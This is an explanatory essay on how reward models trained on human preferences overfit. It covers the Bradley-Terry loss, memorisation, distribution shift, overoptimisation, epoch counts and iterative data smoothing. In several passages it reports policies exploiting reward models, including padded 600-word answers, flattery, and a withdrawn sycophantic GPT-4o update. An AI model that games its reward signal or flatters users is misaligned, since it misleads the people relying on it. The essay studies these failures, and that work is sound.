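# Whether reward models trained on human preferences overfit, and how

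## Reward models and what it means for one to overfit

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. To train it, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which one they prefer, and adjust the network until the preferred response tends to get the higher score. A second model, the policy, then learns to produce responses that score highly. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of a longer process that now also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

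The score stands in for a human judgement that would cost too much to collect for every response the policy produces in training. It is imperfect because the comparisons are few relative to the responses a policy could write, the raters disagree with one another, and the responses they saw came from particular models at a particular time. When a policy trained on this score becomes long-winded or flattering, people often say that its reward model overfit. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026), for instance, lists verbose, sycophantic and over-formatted answers as signs that a policy has exploited an overfit reward model. But people use "overfit" for at least five different problems, and the remedy for one may not help with another.

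### From comparisons to scores

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) gave an early full account of the method for language models. Stiennon and colleagues took posts from Reddit, gathered summaries of each post from several models and from the original posters, and paid labelers to pick the better of two. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons faster by having labelers rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36.

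People often disagree about these choices. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely, but the labelers still agreed with researchers only 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In the work of Ouyang and colleagues, two labelers agreed on 72.6% of pairs. Some of the labels are therefore noise for the purpose of prediction, and even a perfect reward model would fail to match the labels on some new pairs, so low accuracy alone is not a sign of overfitting.

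A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good responses. The language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long vector of numbers, called its hidden state, and a final layer turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace this final layer with a linear head, a single row of initially random weights that multiplies the hidden state of the last token to produce one number. Training then adjusts both the head and the rest of the network. Nearly everything the reward model can represent therefore comes from pretraining, while training on a relatively small set of comparisons determines how the model uses it.

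To turn scores into a prediction about people, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. It squeezes any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero gives one half. As Lambert points out in deriving the formula, only differences matter: adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average over all comparisons of

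loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This is the cross-entropy loss, and the difference inside it is the reward margin. Suppose the reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5. The margin in A's favour is 1, and the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability σ(1) = 0.731. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the rater chose B, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.693 whichever response the rater chose.

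The loss never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it on a pair that the model already orders correctly by widening the margin. A margin of 3 brings the loss down to 0.049, but if a rater prefers the other response, the same margin gives a loss of 3.049. If 73.1% of raters prefer A, the lowest average loss any model can achieve on fresh raters is 0.582, at a margin of exactly 1. A training loss far below 0.582 on such pairs means that the network has fitted the answers of the particular raters in the training data, including the chance variation in those answers.

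### From scores to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the policy generates n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning is more thorough: it uses the scores of the policy's responses as rewards and updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

A policy free to do anything for a high score may wander into strange text that no rater ever saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues used the reward

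R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy's probability of writing y, π₀ the starting model's probability of writing it, and β a number that sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model would write a response once in a million tries and the policy writes it once in a thousand, the logarithm is 6.9, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.69 of its reward.

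The average of that logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model to the policy. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy concentrates on responses the starting model would rarely have given. For a toy model with two possible responses, moving from even odds to 90% and 10% gives a KL divergence of 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

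KL divergence also measures how hard someone has optimised. For best-of-n it has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for choosing the best of 16 responses and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning requires far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in score, so one cannot compare the two methods by KL alone. They also note that a small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

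### Five meanings of one word

The most common technical meaning of overfitting is a gap between performance on the training data and performance on new data. This generalisation gap is L(source) − L(train), where L(train) is the average loss on the comparisons used in training and L(source) is the expected loss on a fresh comparison from the same source. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) uses overfitting to mean that this gap becomes large, while *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) uses it for the cause, which is that the trained parameters depend too much on the particular dataset that was sampled. Developers can't compute L(source), so they estimate it with held-out data, which are comparisons from the same source not used in training.

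Testing a reward model on comparisons from new labelers is a stronger check for overfitting than testing it on new comparisons from the labelers it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for the labelers in training and 69.6% for those left out. They interpreted the small drop as a sign that the model had learned more than the preferences of the labelers it was trained on.

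A gap between training and held-out accuracy does no harm by itself, though. A model with 95% accuracy in training and 72% on held-out pairs is better than one with 71% and 70%. A model overfits in the strict sense when fitting the peculiarities of its sample makes its held-out performance worse than it would otherwise have been. Detecting this requires a second model for comparison, such as an earlier checkpoint or the same network trained with a different recipe. Ouyang and colleagues report a clear instance. When they shuffled all the comparisons from their rankings into one dataset, each response appeared in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. When they instead processed all comparisons from one ranking together, using the same human judgements, held-out accuracy and held-out loss both improved markedly.

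Loss can also rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model orders 70 of 100 held-out pairs correctly. If every margin has size 1, the average loss is 0.61. If training stretches every margin to 3 without changing the order of any pair, accuracy stays at 70% but the loss rises to 0.95. The model is now worse at predicting preferences, though it ranks responses exactly as well as before. The stretch doesn't affect best-of-n selection, but it matters for reinforcement learning because tripling every score has the same effect as cutting β to a third. Lambert reports that most developers train for only one epoch, or one pass over the comparisons, to avoid overfitting.

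Memorisation concerns single examples. A model has memorised a pair if it predicts that pair correctly because the pair was in its training set. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) made this precise as the change in the prediction on an example when one adds the example to the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues carry the idea over to reward models. They train the same model on 25 random subsets of a dataset, arranged so that each pair appears in 20 subsets and is absent from 5, and compute

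memorisation = average probability of the right answer with the pair in training − average probability with the pair left out.

A pair with an average probability of 0.95 when it is in the training data and 0.60 when it is left out scores 0.35. They stress that the measure is relative. A pair at 0.95 and 0.93 scores 0.02, as does a poorly predicted pair at 0.32 and 0.30, so they also look at the two averages separately. Averaging the score over all pairs gives the gap between training and held-out performance, in probabilities instead of losses. Like that gap, memorisation can be large while held-out performance is still improving. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, treats memorisation and overfitting as distinct phenomena.

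Interpolation means fitting every training label, including the noisy ones. For a reward model, this means a positive margin on every training pair, or 100% training accuracy. This is impossible if two raters gave opposite answers on the same pair, or if raters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, because no assignment of single scores can satisfy all of those labels. Comparisons taken from one person's ranking never conflict in this way. The direct test for interpolation is to flip a known share of the labels at random before training and check whether the network fits the flipped ones. *SoK* cites an experiment in which even fairly small image classifiers fitted entirely random labels.

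A network can interpolate without memorising much, since it would have got the easy pairs right anyway. Interpolating noise does damage in some cases but not others. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, relabelled 30% of the dogs in an image dataset as cats and trained a network until it fitted every label. On new images, the network then mistook roughly 30% of dogs for cats, but its predictions for other classes were unaffected. Fitting the noise did harm here because "dog" was still the best guess for every dog. When interpolating noisy labels does little harm to held-out error, statisticians call it benign overfitting, though by the strict definition it is barely overfitting at all.

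A reward model trains on responses from certain models and then scores the responses of a policy that keeps changing. It fails under distribution shift when its loss on pairs of the policy's responses, L(use), is much higher than L(source). Held-out data from the original source cannot reveal this failure. It can be detected by having the same kind of raters compare pairs of the policy's own responses and checking the reward model against their answers.

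Work on image classifiers shows how to separate the two kinds of error. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one benchmark and 11 to 14 on the other. They considered three causes: chance variation in the new sample, years of tuning against the old test set, and a difference between the old and new distributions. Chance could account for only about one point in a sample of 10,000. If tuning were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but the models with the best scores on the old test set lost the least. That left a difference in distribution as the explanation. A reward model can still do well on data from a new source, however. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was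 trained only on Reddit summaries, but on summaries of news articles it agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%).

Overoptimisation also involves the policy. Gao and colleagues define it as optimising against a learned model so far that the true objective suffers. As the policy moves away from its starting point, the learned score keeps rising, while true quality rises, levels off and then falls. Detecting this requires a measure of quality other than the reward model under study. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model's score and tracked its gold score. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier run this kind of test with human labelers. They trained policies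 with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked the labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

They write in the caption for that result that optimisation "eventually overfits". Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, objects to treating overfitting and overoptimisation as the same thing, because in overfitting both scores measure the same task on different splits of the data, whereas in overoptimisation the policy really does get better at the score, but the score was never quite the right thing to measure. Other researchers dispute how clear that distinction is. Even people who make it use the terms loosely, and the same chapter also describes overfitting as training on data too narrow for the later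 evaluations, which is distribution shift.

### Three invented cases

Of these five meanings, only the gap between training and held-out performance can be overfitting in the strict sense, and only when training has made held-out performance worse. Memorisation and interpolation are ways of fitting a sample, and may or may not make held-out performance worse. Distribution shift and overoptimisation involve outputs or a standard of quality that the held-out comparisons do not contain. Three hypothetical reward models, with made-up numbers, show how much the meanings differ.

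| Measurement | Memoriser | Narrow model | Faithful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 99% | 74% | 74% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 75% | 74% | 74% |
| Held-out accuracy if training had stopped early | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy on the policy's outputs, same raters | 74% | 55% | 74% |
| Agreement with expert judges on the policy's outputs | 73% | 54% | 56% |

The memoriser is not overfitted in the strict sense if its held-out loss is lower than the early version's, because stopping early would also have made it worse on new pairs. Many people would still call it badly overfitted on the first two rows alone, since it has a gap of 24 points and comes close to interpolating its data. Such a model is less odd than it sounds, as Verhoeven and colleagues cite work in which memorisation helps generalisation and other work in which learning is impossible without it. If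 early stopping would have given 79% on new pairs, the same network with the same gap would be a plain case of overfitting.

A reward model trained on a narrow range of responses can fail without showing a gap between training and held-out accuracy. Suppose every response in its training data is 50 to 150 words long, the longer one in each pair is usually more complete, and the model learns to favour length. It does equally well on held-out pairs because they have the same lengths and the same pattern. The policy then learns to write 600 words of padding, which the reward model scores highly and the raters dislike. Stiennon and colleagues found a milder form of this in their work on summarisation. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model gave the improved version the higher score 62.6% of the time, while human judges chose it 76.4% of the time.

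This is failure under distribution shift. If the policy's true quality first rose and has since fallen, it is overoptimisation too. It is tempting to say that the narrow model has overfitted to its training distribution, and Verhoeven and colleagues write in something like this way when they describe a reward model overfitting and memorising shortcuts peculiar to a dataset. But the strict sense concerns accidents of a sample, and those wash out as the sample grows. The link between length and preference is no accident here. It holds throughout the source, and a hundred times as many comparisons from that source would only confirm it. What would help is a few thousand comparisons of long, padded responses. (In a small dataset a shortcut can also arise by chance. Then held-out accuracy would suffer, and the word would fit.)

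The faithful model predicts its raters' choices as well as the noise in those choices allows, including on the policy's outputs. But the raters systematically favour confident answers over correct ones, so the model predicts the experts' judgements little better than chance. A policy trained on it will grow more confident and, past some point, less accurate. That decline is overoptimisation. It is not overfitting, because the model has learned exactly the pattern in its data, and cleaner training on more of the same judgements would reproduce the bias more precisely.

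Something close to this has happened more than once. Stiennon and colleagues report that an earlier project on learning from human feedback produced summaries that its labelers rated highly but its researchers thought were fairly poor. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, the update used a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the new version did well on offline benchmarks and was preferred by users in trial comparisons. Expert testers had said that it felt off. Testing on held-out clicks could not have revealed this problem, because those clicks come from the same users as the training clicks. Stiennon and colleagues tried to avoid the earlier project's problem by giving labelers detailed instructions, answering their questions in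 a shared chat room, and checking the labelers' choices against their own throughout the project, as they alternated between collecting comparisons and retraining their models.

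## What happens when a reward model is trained on the same comparisons more than once

The easiest way to check for overfitting in the strict sense is to train a reward model on the same comparisons for several epochs and test it on held-out data after each one. Developers have worried about repeating data since the first deep reward models, and many now stop after one epoch. The best-known evidence for stopping there concerns held-out loss. Accuracy seems to suffer much less, and the difference matters only for some uses of a reward model.

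### Early reward models and their validation sets

The first large experiments trained reward models on the same comparisons many times. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They had only about 700 choices for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. On Atari, they trained the reward model for 200 epochs before the agent started learning, because an agent that started with an untrained reward model might irreversibly learn a bad policy.

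To limit overfitting from this repetition, Christiano and colleagues monitored loss on a validation set, which is held-out data used to adjust training. They trained several reward models (usually three) and averaged their scores. Each model learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the full set. Drawing N times from N comparisons misses any given one with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is close to 1/e, or 37%. They held out a fraction 1/e of the data to validate each model. They also penalised large weights in the network, and tuned the penalty so that validation loss stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times training loss. With a training loss of 0.40, for example, they would have accepted a validation loss between 0.44 and 0.60. A higher validation loss meant the penalty was too weak, and a lower one meant it was so strong that it limited what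 the network could learn.

This rule limits the gap between training and held-out loss but doesn't guarantee the lowest possible held-out loss, so it guards against overfitting in the strict sense only indirectly.

A second precaution went into the prediction formula. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. For a reward margin m, the predicted probability of the rater's choice becomes

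0.9 × σ(m) + 0.05.

This probability never falls below 0.05, so the loss on a single comparison can't exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.0. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, a pair that the model orders wrongly by a margin of 10 has a loss of about 10 and a large gradient, which pushes the network to fit the label. Under the modified formula, the gradient for such a pair is almost zero, so training does little to make the network memorise a label that the rater entered by mistake.

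### InstructGPT and the one-epoch rule

By 2022 reward models had become far larger and started from pretrained language models. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that learned to follow instructions from human feedback, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% gave similar results, but with more than one epoch the model quickly overfitted and validation loss got obviously worse, so they trained for only one.

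That is direct evidence of overfitting in the strict sense, since the same network did better on new data when it was trained less. The validation prompts came from users who had contributed nothing to the training set, so the network couldn't do well on them by having learned those users' requests.

It is less clear why two epochs hurt here when Christiano and colleagues could run 200. They penalised large weights and checked the effect against validation data, which probably helped. A large pretrained network also starts with a detailed representation of text, and may be able to identify an individual response after seeing it once. No experiment has separated these explanations by training both kinds of network on the same comparisons.

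### Nine responses, thirty-six comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues' reward model also overfitted within a single epoch when they shuffled the comparisons from all their rankings together. A ranking of nine responses supplies 36 comparisons, but the eight between neighbours (first against second, second against third, and so on) determine the other 28, so the 36 are not independent judgements.

In the shuffled dataset, the response ranked fifth of nine appears in eight updates scattered through the epoch, so one pass over the pairs trains on that response eight times. Training pushes its score up in the four updates where it is paired with a lower-ranked response and down in the four where it is paired with a higher-ranked one. Each time, the network can reduce its loss a little by adjusting its score for that particular text, without learning anything about what makes a response good.

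The remedy was to process each ranking as a unit. The network scores all K responses in the ranking, and the loss for the prompt is the average over all the pairs,

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)).

The network's weights then change once for the whole ranking. If all nine scores start out equal, the four comparisons that raise the fifth response's score exactly cancel the four that lower it, and training mostly changes the scores of the responses at the top and bottom. The network also processes each response only once, which saves a lot of computation.

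This change improved held-out results, but batching by prompt also reduces the number of updates and changes how much each prompt counts. A prompt with nine ranked responses supplies six times as many examples as a prompt with four when the dataset is shuffled, but the two count equally when comparisons are batched. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model no longer overfitting, which fits their results over multiple epochs, but some of it may come from the fewer updates or the different weighting.

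Pairs from one ranking can also make a test misleading if they are divided between the training and test sets. If A beats B and B beats C in the training data, a network that has merely memorised scores for the three responses will correctly predict that A beats C in the test. Developers who split a dataset pair by pair will therefore underestimate overfitting. Splitting by user, as Ouyang and colleagues did, avoids this because it keeps all comparisons for a prompt in the same set.

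### Why loss can get worse while accuracy holds

A year later Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that held-out accuracy did not fall significantly when they trained a reward model for five epochs, which seems to contradict the one-epoch rule. Their reward models started from a language model with 7 billion parameters and were trained on three preference datasets. They normally stopped training when held-out accuracy no longer rose, usually after one or two epochs.

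Both findings can be true because Ouyang and colleagues described loss and Singhal and colleagues described accuracy, and loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. The table below extends the earlier example of a model that orders 70 of 100 held-out pairs correctly, with all its margins the same size.

| Size of every margin | Predicted probability of being right | Loss on each correct pair | Loss on each wrong pair | Mean loss |
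|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.356 | 1.206 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.613 |
| 1.8 | 86% | 0.153 | 1.953 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 3.049 | 0.949 |

Every row except the first describes a model with 70% accuracy. The loss is lowest when the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probability matches the share of pairs it gets right. By a margin of 1.8, the loss is no better than that of a model that gives every pair even odds. At 3 it is much worse, because each of the 30 wrong pairs adds about 3 to the total loss, while the loss on the 70 correct pairs has almost no room left to fall.

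Training a reward model for more epochs spreads its scores further apart, because once the model ranks most of its training pairs correctly, this is the easiest way to lower its training loss. The gaps also widen on new pairs, including those the model ranks incorrectly.

Rescaling a reward model's scores can help distinguish this kind of damage from a loss of ranking ability. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared two theories of how people choose between short stretches of behaviour. It fitted a scaling factor for each theory on part of the data and measured loss on the rest, so that the arbitrary scale of the rewards wouldn't affect the result. The losses were 0.62 and 0.57, against 0.69 for guessing. A developer could rescale two checkpoints of a reward model in the same way. In the table, dividing every score by 3 brings the last model's loss from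 0.949 back to 0.613. If the later checkpoint still has the higher loss when each uses its best scaling factor, the extra epochs have damaged more than its overall confidence.

The difference between loss and accuracy probably doesn't fully explain Singhal and colleagues' result, however. They also tracked the margins on individual training pairs over several epochs and found that most stayed near zero. The model had barely learned most of its data, so it had little chance to become overconfident about it. A small decline in accuracy could also easily go unnoticed, because an accuracy of 70% measured on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

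Repetition can also make a reward model's rankings worse. When Ouyang and colleagues stopped training the network repeatedly on the same responses, both its accuracy and its loss improved. Fitting a wrong label can change the order of similar responses as well as the gap between their scores.

The same split between validation loss and performance is starker in supervised fine-tuning, where a language model learns to imitate example responses. Ouyang and colleagues found that validation loss began to rise after one epoch there too, but they trained for 16 because human ratings of the model's output kept improving. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), language models trained repeatedly on long worked solutions to problems. After 16 epochs they had memorised the examples almost perfectly, whether there were 200 or 3,200 of them. Validation loss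 rose substantially during training, while accuracy on reasoning tests kept improving. These results give only limited support for repeating data when training reward models, because in reinforcement learning the policy trains directly on the reward model's scores, whereas users of a fine-tuned language model see its text and not its probabilities.

### When the size of the margin matters to a policy

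A uniform stretch of the scores makes no difference to best-of-n selection, but in reinforcement learning it acts like a weaker KL penalty. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting model and β the strength of the penalty, as before. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and β is 0.5. With a margin of 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. With a margin of 3 it gives that response 99.8% of the time. The policy has all but abandoned the other response, even if three raters in ten would have chosen it.

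Developers can remove a uniform stretch by rescaling the scores before reinforcement learning, as Christiano and colleagues did by normalising the rewards to a constant standard deviation. Rescaling can make a real difference to the finished policy, but it doesn't always improve it. Singhal and colleagues trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without dividing the scores by their running standard deviation. On a dataset of answers to general questions, the policy's average reward rose from −0.45 to 0.25 without rescaling, but only to −0.05 with it. A panel of language models that stood in for human judges preferred the rescaled policy's answers 49% of the time on that dataset, and 46% and 41% of the time on the other two.

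Rescaling can't correct margins that have grown unevenly. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, 1 and 2. A policy that always gives the middle response earns 1 on average, and so does a second policy that gives the worst half the time and the best half the time. If further training moves the scores to 0, 1 and 6, the order and accuracy stay the same, but the second policy now earns 3 on average while the first still earns 1, so reinforcement learning will favour the second. Dividing all three scores by the same number doesn't change this. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning therefore has reason to check held-out loss as well as accuracy, even after correcting the overall scale.

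### Practice since 2025

Training for one epoch was still the usual choice when Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested it in *RewardBench 2*. They list the reward models behind Llama 2 and Anthropic's early assistant among those trained for a single epoch. They also list several open reward models from 2024, including Skywork-Reward, OffsetBias and the QRM family, whose developers got strong results with two or more epochs. The developers of these newer models generally didn't explain how they chose the number.

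Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs, varying the base model, the preference data and the learning rate. They tested the models on a new benchmark of 1,865 prompts, where the task is usually to pick the one good response out of four. Training for three epochs occasionally helped a little, particularly at low learning rates, but never brought a strong benefit. Training for two epochs improved accuracy in some configurations. The paper lists the best model for each of 18 combinations of base model and training data, and eight of those models had trained for two epochs.

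This is good evidence that a second epoch doesn't necessarily do harm, but weaker evidence that it helps. If the number of epochs made no difference and a developer trained equal numbers of models for one and two epochs, about half of the best models would still have been trained for two. Adding new data helped more reliably than a second pass over the same data, which helped only sometimes. For every base model on which Malik and colleagues made the comparison, combining two preference datasets gave a better average score than using either alone.

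The benchmark also can't show whether the second epoch caused overfitting in the strict sense. Its prompts and responses come from different sources than the training comparisons, so a model could get worse at predicting new comparisons from its training source and still improve on the benchmark. Most of the benchmark result is accuracy, which ignores confidence. One small part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the gap between the model's scores for right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among its scores for right ones. But multiplying every score by 3 would multiply both the gap and the spread by 3, so this part wouldn't detect uniform scaling either.

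Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO using 17 of their reward models and found that several of the reward models that produced good policies had been trained for more than one epoch. This is reassuring, but the test was not very sensitive. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, provided that they shared the policy's base model and training prompts. If a difference of almost 20 points in benchmark score makes little difference to the policy, modest damage from a second epoch probably wouldn't either.

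More recent evidence favours the older rule. In their 2026 study of memorisation, Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models for three epochs and found that validation loss and accuracy were both best after the first. The final accuracy was only slightly lower. Training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch. A network learning only general patterns would improve gradually across epochs, so the sharp drops mean that the reward models had retained something about individual pairs after seeing them once.

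The two studies differ in ways that could explain their different results. Verhoeven and colleagues used a language model with 1 billion parameters, and their labels came from hundreds of ordinary users with their own tastes. They also tested each model on users who were not in its training data. Most of the base models that Malik and colleagues used had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the larger of their two datasets consisted of 270,000 judgements by GPT-4o. A single language model is likely to be more consistent than hundreds of people, which would leave less noise for a second epoch to fit.

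## Errors from few, noisy and unevenly spread comparisons

Chance variation in raters' choices cancels out over many similar comparisons, but when there are only a few, a reward model can learn something false from it. Statisticians call the resulting error sampling variance, and it is the textbook cause of overfitting.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, argued that sampling variance explains both why reward models get worse after one epoch and why policies trained on them overoptimise. They attributed both problems mainly to uneven data, in which raters compare some responses often and others hardly at all. To make the argument exact, they replaced the language model with a short list of options and the reward model with a table with one score per option.

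### One comparison that goes the wrong way

Suppose three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and raters choose between them as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Option 1 then beats either of the others with probability σ(1), or 0.73. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2 but only one comparison of options 1 and 3.

Option 1 will win about 731 of the 1,000 comparisons with option 2. The scores that make this record most probable have a margin close to the correct value of 1, and chance will rarely move the estimate by more than 0.15.

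Option 3 appears in only one comparison, so the noise in it cannot average out. Option 3 wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, maximum likelihood, the principle behind the usual loss, ranks option 3 infinitely far above option 1, because the loss on a pair keeps falling as its margin widens. A policy that maximises the learned reward will then always pick option 3, whose true reward is 0.

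If option 1 wins, the order is right but the margin is still infinite, so the table assigns zero probability to a choice that 27% of raters would make. A single comparison therefore ruins the held-out loss whichever option wins, but it makes the ranking wrong only if the less popular option wins. A few more comparisons of the same pair help a great deal.

| Comparisons of options 1 and 3 | Chance of an infinite margin | Chance of the wrong order |
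|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 27% |
| 3 | 41% | 18% |
| 5 | 21% | 12% |
| 9 | 6% | 7% |

Zhu and colleagues turned the example into a theorem. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the maximum-likelihood scores do worse than the true scores on fresh comparisons by an arbitrarily large margin. In the proof, each comparison has a 1/n chance of being between options 1 and 3, so the dataset contains exactly one such comparison with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1), which is at least 0.36. Option 3 wins that comparison with probability at least 0.26, so both happen with probability above 0.09. When they do, a policy that picks the top-scoring option also loses a full unit of true reward.

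The rare pair in this theorem becomes rarer as the dataset grows. If its share of the comparisons stayed fixed, maximum likelihood would converge to the true scores, and this kind of overfitting would disappear with enough data.

This error would also take a very long time to appear in the held-out loss. Only about one in a thousand held-out comparisons is between options 1 and 3. If the table ranks option 3 above option 1 by a margin of 10, the expected loss on that pair is 7.3, but the average over all held-out comparisons is only 0.007 higher than with the true scores. Raising the average by 0.1 would take a margin of about 138. Under plain gradient descent, the margin on a single comparison grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a margin of 10 takes about 8,000 times as many steps as a margin of 1.

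One rare pair therefore can't explain why held-out loss rises after a single epoch, but many rare pairs might, because their contributions add up. Zhu and colleagues say their example stands for the high-dimensional case, where a model has about as many dimensions as comparisons and some dimensions have very little data. They simulated this case with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 options, and found that ordinary training overfitted. But they averaged the test loss over all pairs, which appears to give rarely compared pairs more weight than they would have in held-out data. They also ran each setting with only one random seed.

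### Stopping early and softening the labels

Zhu and colleagues also explain why stopping early helps. If every option starts with the same score, then after one step of gradient descent on the whole dataset

r(a) − r(b) = α × [(wins of a − losses of a) − (wins of b − losses of b)],

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose option 1 won 731 of its comparisons with option 2 and lost its only comparison with option 3. It has 461 more wins than losses, option 3 has one more win than losses, and option 2 has 462 more losses than wins. Option 1 still comes out on top, because an option that appears once can move only a little. An epoch of training with small batches contains many steps instead of one, but an option that appears once still gets only one update per epoch.

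This protection has a drawback, because the formula mixes up how good an option is with how often it was compared. An option that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons scores 200, while one that won 90 of 100 scores only 80. Stopping after one step gives higher scores in the table to options that raters saw often, as long as they won more than they lost.

Iterative data smoothing tries to keep the protection while training for longer. Each comparison starts with a label y of 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 if the rater chose the second. The reward model trains on these labels for one epoch. Each label then moves part of the way towards the model's own prediction p for that comparison,

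new y = (1 − β) × y + β × p,

and the next epoch uses the new labels. In their experiments with neural networks, Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.7.

Suppose a rater chose the first response but the model, having learned from similar comparisons, predicts only a 30% chance of that choice. In the first epoch, the comparison's upward pull on the score margin is the label minus the prediction, y − p, or 0.7. The label is then updated to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, which reduces the pull to 0.21. If the prediction stays at 30%, the pull in the following epoch is 0.06. The comparison then has almost no effect on training, which helps if the rater made a mistake but does harm if the model's prediction was wrong.

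With β at 0.7, this pull totals at most 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, times its first-epoch value, however many epochs are run. The method therefore works much like stopping training after one or two epochs, but more gradually.

The theoretical case for the method is that, when the scores are kept in a table, a pair's scores move faster the more often raters have compared it, while the labels soften at the same speed for every pair. The scores of a common pair therefore have time to match the raters' choices before the labels change much. On a rare pair, the labels soften first, so the scores stay nearly equal and the policy gains little by favoring an option that raters hardly ever saw.

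The proof has a weakness, however. In Zhu and colleagues' equations, the labels and scores stop changing only when every label is one half, even for pairs that raters have compared a million times, and all scores are equal. The scores are accurate only for a while, after they have matched the data and before the labels have drifted too far toward one half, so in this analysis the remedy also depends on when training stops.

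Those equations also differ from the algorithm as written. They give a won comparison the label y and a lost one the label 1 − y, whereas the algorithm moves both labels towards the same predicted probability. For one pair in a table, with small steps, the algorithm as written comes to rest at a margin m that satisfies

σ(m) = μ − k × m,

where μ is the share of comparisons that the first option won and k is the speed of the labels divided by the speed of the scores. This is the same solution that maximum likelihood gives with a penalty on the squared margin, much like the weight penalty of Christiano and colleagues. If k is 1 for an option that won its only comparison, the margin settles at 0.40 instead of growing for ever. For a pair with 1,000 comparisons k is then 0.001, and the margin settles at 0.995, almost exactly the true value of 1. The method doesn't have to end in indifference,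 but the result depends on two step sizes that a developer has to tune.

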